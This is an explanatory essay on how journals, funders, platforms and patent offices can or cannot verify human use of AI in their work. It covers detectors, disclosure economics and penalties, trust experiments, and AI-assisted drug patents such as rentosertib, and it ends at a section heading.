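# Verifying AI involvement in patents, papers, grants, code and safety work

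## What AI provenance is and why only the author knows it

The provenance of a piece of work is the true account of who or what produced it, and how. Art dealers and archivists have long used the word for the history of a painting or a document. Since chatbots came into everyday use, people have also applied it to how much of a patent application, scientific paper, grant proposal, computer program or safety evaluation came from an AI system. Patent offices, journals, funding agencies and software projects have all written rules that depend on the answer. The people who did the work know it, but those who enforce the rules usually have to take their word for it.

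An editor at a scientific journal opens a twelve-page manuscript. Its author may have worked out the argument and written every sentence, then asked a chatbot to correct the grammar. Or the chatbot may have proposed the central idea and an outline, which the author wrote up without further help. Or the author may have supplied the argument, received a full draft from the chatbot, and rebuilt it paragraph by paragraph, correcting the reasoning along the way. Any of these routes could produce the same twelve pages, so the editor cannot tell from reading them which one the author took. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes histories like these and adds that a document may pass from person to machine and back several times before anyone submits it.

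AI involvement is the part an AI system played in a piece of work, from correcting grammar to supplying the central idea. No single scale captures it. Schnell separates who supplied the ideas, who settled the structure, who produced the words, who revised them, and how far the result depended on the help. *From Formulation to Articulation*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, considers a theorem whose authors proved most of it themselves but took one decisive lemma (an intermediate result) from an AI. Calling the theorem either "human-proved" or "AI-proved" would hide how it came about. Even if the authors verify the lemma line by line, an AI still helped to produce it.

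Provenance also differs from authorship, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. An author approves the work and answers for it, which software cannot do, so a paper's provenance may include extensive work by an AI system that is not listed as an author. A full provenance record would include the model and its version, the prompts, the outputs, the changes people made and the alternatives they rejected.

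Schnell's paper comes with a short record of this kind. He chose the problem and the direction of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and titles and generated parts of the early drafts, and he then rewrote most sections. The account is unusually candid, but a reader cannot confirm it. A claim is verifiable if someone other than the person making it can confirm it, and most statements about AI use do not meet that standard. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes current disclosures as "largely self-attested", with no mechanism for checking their accuracy or scope.

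### What software can add

Software often does better than the editor. A detector is a program that estimates from a finished text whether an AI wrote it, and general-purpose language models can now do the same job. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models whether a human or a machine had the ideas in each text, and which of them wrote the prose. The best models sort texts well among the four possible combinations, so people other than the author can learn something about how a text was made.

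Still, the editor gets only an estimate, and someone had to choose what the estimated label means. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a language model has reworked, however lightly, as AI prose. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only once the editing passes a threshold. A manuscript with a few machine-corrected sentences can therefore get different labels from two tools that are both working as designed. When a detector flags a newly published article, nobody outside can settle whether it was right. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot independently verify who wrote such articles.

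Some newer tools try to measure how much of a text is human, usually by calculating how well the person's prompt predicts the final wording. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) changed only the prompt on record for a set of articles, and the same articles scored as mostly human or mostly machine. They conclude that such scores cannot establish the human share without evidence of what the person added and how the text came about, and it is the author who holds that evidence.

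### Private facts, provable and unprovable

Many private facts are easy to prove. A debtor and a creditor may be the only people who know that a debt was paid, but the debtor can prove it with a receipt. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) uses this example in a theory of what a court can enforce. Bull and Watson call a receipt or a cancelled cheque hard evidence because it exists only if the debtor paid, and they call a friend's testimony a cheap document because the debtor can produce it whether or not the payment was made.

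An author who worked with a chatbot has the transcript as evidence, since, forgery aside, it exists only because they did so. An author who worked without one has no equivalent document. They can sign a statement saying so, but a chatbot user can sign the same statement. They can show their drafts, but someone who took the main idea from a chatbot and then wrote ten drafts can show those too. A chatbot user can produce any document that a non-user can.

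Bull and Watson have a theorem that shows what follows. Write D(a) for the set of documents that a party can produce when the true state of affairs is a. The party can "positively distinguish" a from b if D(a) contains some document that D(b) lacks. A contract can then pay party 1 more in state a than in state b only if

- party 1 can positively distinguish a from b, or
- party 2 can positively distinguish b from a.

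Suppose a journal rewards authors for working without AI. Authors who do so have no document that proves it, because anything they could show could also exist if they had used AI. The journal could still enforce the rule if it had its own evidence of AI use, but the authors hold the transcripts, so the journal has no hard evidence to enforce the rule with. A rule that rewarded authors for using AI would be enforceable, because users would show their transcripts. Detectors and watermarks are attempts to give the journal its own evidence. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a model's operator builds into its output so that others can recognise it later.

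Real verification is harder than the model in one way and easier in another. In the model, both parties know the truth and the court does not, whereas an editor usually knows no more than the court would. Documents in the model either exist or don't, but real evidence varies in strength. A complete recording of someone's keystrokes does not rule out a chatbot on another device, but it makes hiding one more laborious than a signed form does.

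An editor who demands the prompts still can't establish whether the author used AI, because an author who replies that there are none may be lying or telling the truth. Bull and Watson describe the same problem with orders to hand over documents, where the court cannot tell a document that a party is withholding from one that never existed. Courts do sometimes draw conclusions from a missing document. In *State v. Simons*, a case Bull and Watson cite, a man accused of selling spirits without a licence did not produce one, and the court took that as sufficient to conclude that he had none. The inference is reasonable because a lawful seller has a licence to show, but an author who did not use a chatbot has no equivalent document.

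In November 2023, a reviewer declared that ChatGPT had written a paper by the ecologist Lizzie Wolkovich, and the editor added that the style seemed unusual. In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), she recounts that within two days she had a file called "tryingtoproveIamnotchatbot", into which she pasted the saved steps of the manuscript from GitHub, a site that stores successive versions of files. She never sent it, partly because she did not think she should have to. The file would have shown the paper growing over time, which is good evidence that she worked on it but weaker evidence of who or what wrote the words.

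Students are in the same position, with less standing to object. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, describes how Leigh Burrell received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her final grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. Some students now record their screens for hours while they do their homework. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that when a journal forbids peer reviewers to use AI, those who used it cannot admit it and those who didn't cannot prove it.

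### Misreporting and honest confusion

Misreporting means giving a false account of AI involvement, and it takes three forms. Silence is leaving the AI out when a disclosure mandate (a rule requiring people to state their AI use) applies. Understatement is admitting a small part of what the AI did and omitting the larger part, for instance writing "language editing" on a paper whose central argument came from a model. Denial is stating that no AI was involved when one was.

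One genuine transcript is enough to disprove an author's denial that they used AI. If the author said nothing, an accuser also needs a rule that clearly required disclosure. Understatement is the hardest to expose because the author has already admitted to using AI. A transcript, a detector's flag and a stray chatbot phrase would each fit the author's statement, so the accuser has to show how much the model did. The philosopher Loi (2026) writes in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that AI help with developing an argument leaves no forensic trace. That is too strong now that models can often identify whose ideas a text contains, but it remains plausible in some cases, such as when a chatbot raised one objection in an early conversation and the author answered it in their own words.

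Many inaccurate statements involve no intent to deceive. Loi describes how honest authors come to under-report their use of AI, particularly when disclosing it may lose them readers' trust. Terms such as "substantial assistance" have no precise boundary, so an author in doubt picks the milder description. Authors also discount early help. If a chatbot helped to find the argument and the author then spent months rewriting, the chatbot comes to seem like scaffolding. Authors also compare themselves with an imagined colleague who pastes in whatever the machine produces, which makes their own use look slight. Loi's remaining mechanism, a deliberately vague phrase like "AI tools were consulted during drafting", is closer to understatement, since the author chose the vagueness.

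Much of the confusion comes from the rules themselves. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) compares publishers' policies. Elsevier allows AI help in preparing a manuscript if the authors supervise and disclose it, while Springer Nature treats AI copy editing separately from generative work, so an author who moves a paper between the two has to classify the same help again. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells applicants in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that they may use AI "in limited aspects" but that it will not consider applications with sections "substantially developed by AI". A researcher who dictated a rough argument and had a model turn it into two clean pages could sincerely put those pages in either category. Castellacci and colleagues complain that a form asking only whether the author used AI groups someone who polished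 their English with someone who had a model produce the statistical analysis.

Whether an inaccurate account of AI use is confusion or misreporting depends on whether the author believed it. Only the author knows that, and there is no record of it. Some institutions try to reduce the problem by telling people how to handle unclear cases. The Linux operating system's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* advises contributors to "choose transparency" when in doubt. This default makes silence harder to excuse, but it doesn't show whether a disclosure is complete.

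### What institutions want provenance for

A patent office needs to know who may own a right. Under US law, only natural persons can be inventors, and the test of inventorship is conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in one's mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, which may even generate ideas as long as a human conceived the claimed invention. It generally presumes that the people named on the application are the inventors. Journals want to assign credit and responsibility. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work, and asks authors to describe how they used chatbots.

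Grant agencies judge originality and have to limit volume. NIH does not regard applications that AI substantially developed as the applicants' own ideas, and the same policy caps how many applications one lead researcher may submit. Code contributions to Linux must be compatible with its licence, and under *AI Coding Assistants* only a human can sign off on them, formally accepting responsibility and certifying where the code came from. Reviewers' time is also scarce, so the Linux kernel guidelines warn contributors to expect more scrutiny the more of a submission a tool generated.

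These institutions ask about different parts of a work's history. An inventor who had the complete idea and let a chatbot write every sentence describing it has no problem with inventorship, but a grant applicant who did the same might well have a problem with the funder.

### Wrong accusations and missed cases

Any provenance check can wrongly flag human-made work as AI-made (a false positive) or pass AI-made work (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of human-made work that the check wrongly flags. A false positive harms one named person, who then has to prove they did not use AI, while a false negative harms readers, rival applicants and the institution a little each, and often nobody notices it.

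Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, most of its accusations can be wrong if AI-made work is rare. Schnell gives an invented example of 10,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-made. The detector catches 95 of those but also flags 5% of the human essays, or 495, so about five in six of the 590 flagged essays are human-written. If half of the essays were AI-made, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Schnell chose round numbers, and the best detectors now make far fewer false accusations, but an institution still needs some idea of how common AI use is to judge how likely a flag is to be correct.

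A journal also needs to have decided which uses of AI it forbids. Suppose a detector flags a manuscript that its author wrote and a chatbot polished. The flag is wrong if the journal bars only machine-generated text and correct if it bars AI altogether. If the journal permits disclosed polishing, whether the flag is correct depends on what the author disclosed.

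## When concealing AI use pays

Journals, funders and platforms can rarely verify AI use, so most ask people to disclose it. A classic argument in economics suggests that authors who used AI would disclose it even without a rule, because readers would take their silence as an admission.

Imagine ten sellers whose goods are worth £1, £2 and so on up to £10. Each knows the value of their own goods and can prove it at no cost, and the buyers know this. If nobody proved anything, buyers would pay the average, £5.50, so every seller whose goods are worth £6 or more gains by proving it. Buyers then realise that the remaining sellers' goods are worth £5 at most and offer £3, so the sellers at £4 and £5 prove their value too. The offer keeps falling until only the £1 seller has no reason to prove anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists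 call the process unravelling.

Unravelling starts when the people with the best news disclose it. Where readers most value unaided work, those people are the authors who used no AI, and they cannot prove it. Because they stay silent, other authors can conceal their AI use by staying silent too.

### Hiding among people with nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye analysed this kind of silence by company managers in 1985, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates his argument. Some managers have no private information about their firm's value, and they cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one of them. Investors mark silent firms down, but not to the lowest possible value, because some silent managers really know nothing. Managers reveal news that is better than a certain threshold and otherwise say nothing.

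Let q be the share of managers without information, x the value of a firm, E(x) its average, and F(x) the share of firms worth less than x. The threshold τ then solves

q(E(x) − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running up to τ.

Investors also value silent firms at τ. The left side is how much uninformed managers raise that value, and the right side is how much managers with bad news lower it. If firm values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 10% of managers are uninformed, τ is about 0.24, so roughly a quarter of the informed managers hide their news. Even if only 1% are uninformed, about 9% of the others hide theirs.

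Authors who used no AI are in the position of the uninformed managers, except that an uninformed manager's firm is worth the average, while unaided work is worth more to these readers than any other work. Suppose unaided work has a value of 1, and the value of AI users' work, to a reader who knew how they had used the AI, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The condition becomes q(1 − τ) = (1 − q)τ²/2. If half of all authors used no AI (q = 0.5), τ is 0.73, and 73% of AI users keep quiet. Readers then value every silent author's work at 0.73, so authors who used no AI lose about a quarter of their work's value without anyone accusing them. If only a tenth of authors used no AI (q = 0.1), the share of AI users who keep quiet falls to 37%, but silent authors' work is then worth only 0.37.

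This calculation makes disclosure look better than it is, because it assumes AI users can prove exactly how much help they had. A transcript cannot rule out other conversations, so even someone who used AI only to correct their grammar can't fully prove it.

Disclosure can also take time or give away a secret to a rival, but Bertomeu and colleagues show that everyone may still disclose despite such drawbacks. The same economists find in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) that imprecise reading can encourage disclosure, because a firm with middling news gains when investors may mistake it for a better one. Vague AI statements might benefit from the same effect. Both papers assume that disclosures are accurate, though, and readers of an AI statement can't be sure that it is.

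Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### A rule, a check and a penalty

Institutions that want more disclosure than this can require it, look for violations and punish the ones they find. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model that combination for content platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, where creators earn a share of the revenue from their posts. A creator who has used AI can label the post or leave it unlabelled, and the platform's detection software may catch an unlabelled one. The choice depends on five quantities:

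- v is the quality of the AI-made work, on a scale where human-made work is worth 1.
- f is the fraction of that value left once viewers know that AI was involved. A lower f means stronger dislike of AI.
- k is the further fraction left when the platform catches a creator who had not disclosed.
- β is the probability that the software catches undisclosed AI use.
- p is the penalty for being caught, in the same units as the work's value.

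A creator who labels the work earns fv. A creator who conceals earns v if the software misses it and fkv − p if the software catches it. The platform's commission and the cost of production affect both choices equally, so they drop out, and disclosure pays when

fv ≥ β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v.

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), viewers discount it by 30% when they learn AI was used (f = 0.7), and they discount it by a further 20% if the use was concealed (k = 0.8). Labelled work is then valued at 0.70. If the software catches 60% of undisclosed use, concealed work has an expected value of 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.8) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.736 before any penalty. Concealment is only slightly better, and a penalty of 0.06 when it is caught is enough to remove the advantage.

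If the software catches only 20%, concealment brings in 0.912 before any penalty. The penalty needed to deter this creator is then 1.06, which is more than the work is worth. Taking down the post and confiscating everything it would have earned is a penalty of only 0.56, so the platform would also have to take away something else, such as the account or the right to post in future.

The penalty needed also depends heavily on how much viewers mind. With v and k as before, it is:

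| Value left after disclosure (f) | Software catches 60% | Software catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

Wu and colleagues assume that detection succeeds more than half the time, so their general results do not cover the 20% column, though an individual creator still makes the same comparison. A 20% detection rate may be realistic for someone who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote it up alone, even though detectors catch fully generated text far more often.

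They also assume that the platform clears any human creator whom the software wrongly flags, and that the creator loses nothing by appealing. If an appeal instead fails and viewers treat the innocent creator like a guilty one, that creator ends up at −0.5 instead of 1 under the penalty of 1.06. An institution with weak detection needs harsh penalties to deter concealment, and the people it wrongly accuses face the same penalties.

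In this model, viewers take unlabelled work at full value unless the software flags it, so silence alone does not lower a work's value. If viewers were as suspicious as Dye's investors, they would place less value on both concealed AI work and honest human work.

### When a mandate helps

Wu and colleagues compare a platform that requires creators to label AI content with one that only labels what its detector catches. The requirement always reduces both the amount of AI content that passes without a label and creators' total earnings. It raises the average quality of posted content only if AI content is worse than human content, because it affects quality mainly by discouraging creators from using AI. The requirement helps a revenue-focused platform only when AI quality and cost savings are both moderate.

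The platform's best penalty for concealment also changes as AI improves. While AI work is poor, the platform sets a penalty high enough that nobody conceals. Later it lowers the penalty, and creators whose viewers most dislike AI don't use it, those in the middle use it secretly, and those whose viewers mind it least use it openly. Once AI work is good enough, the best penalty is zero. With 60% detection and k = 0.8, creators then conceal whenever f is below about 0.77, which is roughly three-quarters of them in a model where f is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

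I wouldn't expect this last result to carry over to journals or patent offices.

A platform earns money from popular posts whether or not their creators are honest about using AI, so it can stop enforcing disclosure without losing that income. Patent offices and journals would still need to know about AI involvement, however good the AI becomes. The creator's choice between disclosing and concealing AI use carries over better to authors, though an author's reward, such as acceptance or a grant, is often all or nothing and doesn't fall gradually as readers become less enthusiastic.

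### Measuring the disclosure penalty

The model assumes values for f and k. Experiments give some idea of their real size, starting with the disclosure penalty, the trust or value that work loses when people are told that AI was involved.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the output, did not prevent the loss of trust. Participants who often used AI reacted the same way. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

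Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that disclosure may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the chance of exposure. If an 18% loss of trust meant an 18% loss of value, f would be 0.82. With k still at 0.8 and no formal penalty, concealment would then yield more value than disclosure whenever the chance of being caught was below about 52%. Trust ratings don't convert so neatly into value, but a low enough chance of exposure would still favor concealment.

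People also expect the penalty. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used the tool. In the second, 1,215 participants read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups.

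The other two experiments found limits to the penalty. In one, 1,718 participants played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well the candidate they chose performed. Those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. All of these participants judged strangers from a short description, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who know each other.

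Researchers disagree about who is penalized most. Reif and colleagues found the same penalty whatever the described employee's age, gender or occupation. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the gap was larger for women and older workers. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics. Younger participants reacted more strongly, which weakens the case that the penalty will fade as a new generation takes over.

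### When disclosure raises trust

Disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) showed research paper abstracts to 69 readers with a background in machine learning. Some were the original abstracts, all written before ChatGPT, some were originals edited by a language model, and some were written by the model from the full paper. About half of the readers were told which kind they were reading. The rest had to guess, and did no better than chance. Everyone rated the abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2.

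Average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.28 among readers who had to guess and 0.83 among those who knew. For the fully generated abstracts, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.54. The study was small and used Llama 3.1 8B, a modest model by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Trust in the human-written abstracts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.78, which suggests that readers responded to certainty about the source rather than to an admission of AI use. Readers who had to guess looked for signs of AI. One suspected AI use in a human-written abstract because its author seemed not to be a native English speaker. Readers who knew the source paid more attention to the evidence and results. Nondisclosure already reduced trust in this experiment because the researchers had asked the guessing group to think about AI involvement, and disclosure relieved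 the suspicion.

The researchers supplied the labels, however, so readers had no reason to doubt them. An author's own statement is less convincing. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested how people treat such statements when money is involved. One group of participants counted emojis in five grids, and some of them could look up an AI's answer for each grid. A second group of 491 people in the UK then decided how much of these workers' £1 bonuses to destroy. Every penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and they gained nothing by it. All of the workers they judged had perfect scores, so only the use of AI differed. In some cases the judges saw how often the worker had really used the AI, and in others they saw only what the worker had reported. On average they destroyed these shares of the bonus:

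| Grids solved with AI | Use observed | Use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges destroyed nearly 10% of the bonus even when they could see that a worker had not used AI, so some of the punishment was spite or indifference. They punished workers slightly more when they had only the worker's report of no use, which fits the idea that people doubt such claims. That small difference comes from an emoji-counting task, which is very different from writing a paper. Workers also had to report a number, so the experiment does not show how judges would have treated workers who disclosed nothing.

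Still, workers had a clear incentive to lie. A worker who had used the AI on every grid lost 32.3% of the bonus on average by saying so, but would have lost 11.5% by claiming not to have used it, with no risk that the judges would find out.

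## Patents: the inventor's declaration

The workers in that experiment could lie about using AI with no risk of being caught. A company that hides an AI's part in an invention also faces little risk when it applies for a patent, because the patent office rarely asks. But a patent lasts for twenty years from filing, and any competitor the company sues in that time has good reason to find out whether a person or an AI came up with the idea.

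### One molecule, two patents

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III. Its Patents Name Only People*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, retraces the drug's discovery using material published by its developer, Insilico Medicine. Insilico's PandaOmics software, which searches for proteins that drive a disease, ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among the candidates of its type. Insilico's scientists chose the site on TNIK where a drug should bind and set further chemical constraints. A second program, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures that would fit. The scientists made and tested some of these, and rentosertib had the best properties.

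Joanna Wang, Insilico's general counsel, writes in *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* (2025) that the software produced a diverse set of candidates and that choosing among them took considerable human expertise. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* describes a mid-stage trial of the resulting drug in which patients on 60 mg a day gained 98.4 mL of lung capacity on average, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 mL. Insilico has now started a phase III trial, the large study that usually precedes approval.

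Insilico holds two US patents on the drug rentosertib. One covers a family of compounds that includes it, and the other covers ways of using such compounds to block an enzyme. Both list only human inventors.

### What the inventors sign

US patent applicants can name only humans as inventors. Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for patents on two inventions and named his system DABUS as the inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications in 2020. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, upheld the refusal because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The court did not decide whether a person can patent something invented with an AI's help. Thaler disclosed the machine's role and received no patent, which makes f zero in the earlier formula.

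Each named inventor must sign an oath or declaration stating that they believe they are the original inventor, or an original joint inventor, of something in the patent's claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers). Because the signer only attests to a belief, a chemist who overestimates their own contribution can sign honestly, and the patent office will normally presume that they are right.

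Whether the signer is correct to believe they are an inventor depends on conception. The inventor needs a specific, settled idea of the solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

In the law review IDEA (2026), patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman review how courts have decided inventorship in cases about molecules. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, company scientists had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and government researchers then confirmed that it acted against the virus. The company's scientists were the inventors, although they had not been sure the drug would work. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the person who first confirmed a compound's activity lost to the person who had already thought of its structure. But in *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had conceived the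 active compound beforehand, so the researcher who picked it out from several was its inventor.

Insilico's scientists apparently learned rentosertib's structure from the software. If the software's proposal counts as an earlier conception, the scientists only confirmed a molecule that came from elsewhere, as MacMillan did. If conception can only happen in a human mind, nobody had conceived the molecule before the scientists recognised it, and they are in the same position as the successful researcher in *Bergendahl*. The second reading fits the current statute better, but it would also make almost anyone who tests a machine's proposal an inventor.

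### From a significant contribution to a mere tool

The USPTO has taken two approaches to AI-assisted inventorship in two years. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) applied the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, to one person working with an AI. For every claim, that person had to contribute significantly to the invention, make a contribution that was not trivial when measured against the whole, and do more than explain what was already well known.

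Under that guidance, only giving the AI a problem might not make someone an inventor, but building a prompt to draw out a particular solution might. Recognising that an output was valuable was not necessarily enough, though a successful experiment on the output sometimes could be. A person could also qualify by designing or training an AI for a specific problem, but not by merely owning one.

Wang objects that the office's worked example of a cancer drug is too simple. The AI in the example scores existing compounds, whereas a real program generates hundreds of candidates over several rounds, and scientists adjust the settings each time.

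Everyone involved in a US patent application must tell the patent office what they know that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent. The 2024 guidance gave as an example evidence that an AI had made the contribution credited to a named inventor. It added that applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship, a position that National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* called ambivalent. Examiners could ask for information if they had a reasonable basis for doubt. In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, the legal scholar Arti Rai doubts that this would have produced many disclosures, because few people would bother to file an application that included the case against granting it.

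In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of this. It now applies the *Pannu* factors only to disputes among humans, and it compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. Old case law lets inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", and the office applies the same rule to ideas from an AI.

| | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working with an AI | Must contribute significantly to every claim | Must have conceived the claimed invention |
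| The AI's own contribution | Counts against a person who added too little | Counts as help from a tool |
| Evidence that an AI did the inventor's part | Applicants have a duty to disclose it | No mention |

A significant contribution to the idea used to be enough, but a lone inventor must now have "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention". Although this requirement is stricter, the new test is easier to pass in practice because examiners have little reason to check whether applicants meet it. Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* (2026) predicts that the change will prevent rejections for insufficient human contribution and leave the question for later litigation. The general duty of disclosure comes from a separate regulation, so it still applies without the 2024 guidance, but applicants no longer have the example of how it applies to AI.

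### Europe, the UK and Japan

Other large offices also require a human inventor and check little. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that the European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is a natural person but not that the right person is named. The office rejected Thaler's applications in 2019, and its appeal board upheld the decision in 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more relaxed in 2024. It held that a human who significantly influenced the result can be the inventor, and that adding a remark that an AI generated the invention is legally irrelevant and no ground for refusal. Kim criticizes the ruling, arguing that it reduces the inventor's name to a legal fiction because any human will do.

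In the UK the inventor is "the actual deviser of the invention", which in practice means a person who contributed to its central concept. The government consulted on AI inventions, received 48 responses and kept the law as it was. Japan's patent office looks for contributions anywhere in the description and drawings, not only in the claims, so there can be more potential inventors there than in the US.

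All these systems depend on people objecting to false lists of inventors. A scientist left off a patent can go to court, and that threat encourages companies to list everyone who contributed. As Shchetynin and colleagues note, an AI cannot do this. The omitted person has the most reason to correct a false list, so when the omitted contributor is an AI, only competitors are left to object.

### What drug patents reveal about AI

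Rai tried to find out how often patents on AI-derived drugs mention the AI. Rai's team started with PitchBook, a database of companies that have received venture capital. In August 2023 it listed 190 firms under AI-powered drug discovery and 408 drug-discovery firms under AI and machine learning, a total of 508 without duplicates. The team read the marketing of those with at least three patents and kept the 28 that appeared to rely on AI alone to find treatments. They then added 12 firms from an earlier review of AI-based firms with drugs in clinical trials, for a total of 40.

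The researchers then collected these firms' US patents and excluded those on software, leaving 135 on the likely products of AI, mostly molecules and ways of using them. Only four (about 3%) mentioned using AI. Patents on molecules generally named the biological target and then a family of compounds that might act on it, without describing how the compounds were found. Rai also read 50 randomly chosen patents on conventionally discovered drugs, which contained little about the discovery process but more than the AI firms' patents did, usually mentioning the older molecules that chemists had altered.

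Insilico's compound patent, first filed in 2019, does not describe the company's AI methods. Insilico's scientists published a two-page summary of those methods in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. The company advertises its use of AI, but someone who read only the patent would not learn of it.

The other 131 patents can't all be counted as misreporting, because Rai inferred AI use partly from marketing, and some firms exaggerate how much AI they use. No rule required these applicants to describe how they found their molecules, and US law doesn't deny a patent because of how the invention was made. The set also ends in December 2023, two months before the first guidance, so it can't show whether the duty in that guidance changed anything. The set does show that a reader can seldom learn from a drug patent what part an AI played.

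### Lemley's prediction

PCMag's *US Patent Office* (2025) quotes Stanford law professor Mark Lemley's response to the 2025 guidance. He suspects that "applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions", that the office will let them, and that their patents will be in trouble if they are ever enforced in court.

The office's presumption makes the second part very likely. The first has no good measure, because Rai's figures show reticence rather than lying. The nearest test of the third so far is a case about deck railings that did not involve AI.

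Fortress Iron, a US company, designed railing panels with a Chinese manufacturer. WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026) names four people who conceived the final design: Fortress's owner, one of its employees, and Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang of the Chinese firm. Fortress's patents listed only the owner and the employee as inventors. When Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement, Digger discovered the omission (Capitanelli, Bazrod and Puknys, *Federal Circuit Affirms District Court's Invalidation of Patents*, 2026), and Fortress admitted it.

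US law usually lets a company correct a patent that lists the wrong inventors. But everyone concerned must first receive notice and a chance to be heard, and Fortress could not find Huang. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can lawfully correct the list. Aldrich (2026) explains in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* that notice is required because being named as an inventor has legal and financial consequences that a person has the right to contest.

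A patent on an invention conceived by AI could fail in the same way. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang, but Crowell's *Who Invented That?* points out that a company whose AI conceived the whole invention would have no inventor it could legally add.

If a rival tried this argument against rentosertib, Steptoe suggests, Insilico could reply that it had named every human who took part in conception, as *Thaler* requires. That would probably satisfy a court that asked only whether the company had left out an inventor, since a machine can't be one, but it might not satisfy a court that asked whether the named people conceived everything in the claim. The 2025 guidance uses the second test, so a challenger can use a test the patent office has approved against patents the office granted without applying that test. Steptoe, writing after the railing case, reports that neither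 the courts nor the patent office has settled how much of a molecule's conception must be human.

Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) warns that a company that names human inventors while knowing an AI conceived its molecule might face a finding of inequitable conduct, meaning deliberate deception of the patent office. Courts can refuse to enforce a patent obtained that way, even if some of its claims would otherwise be valid.

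### Reconstructing an idea years later

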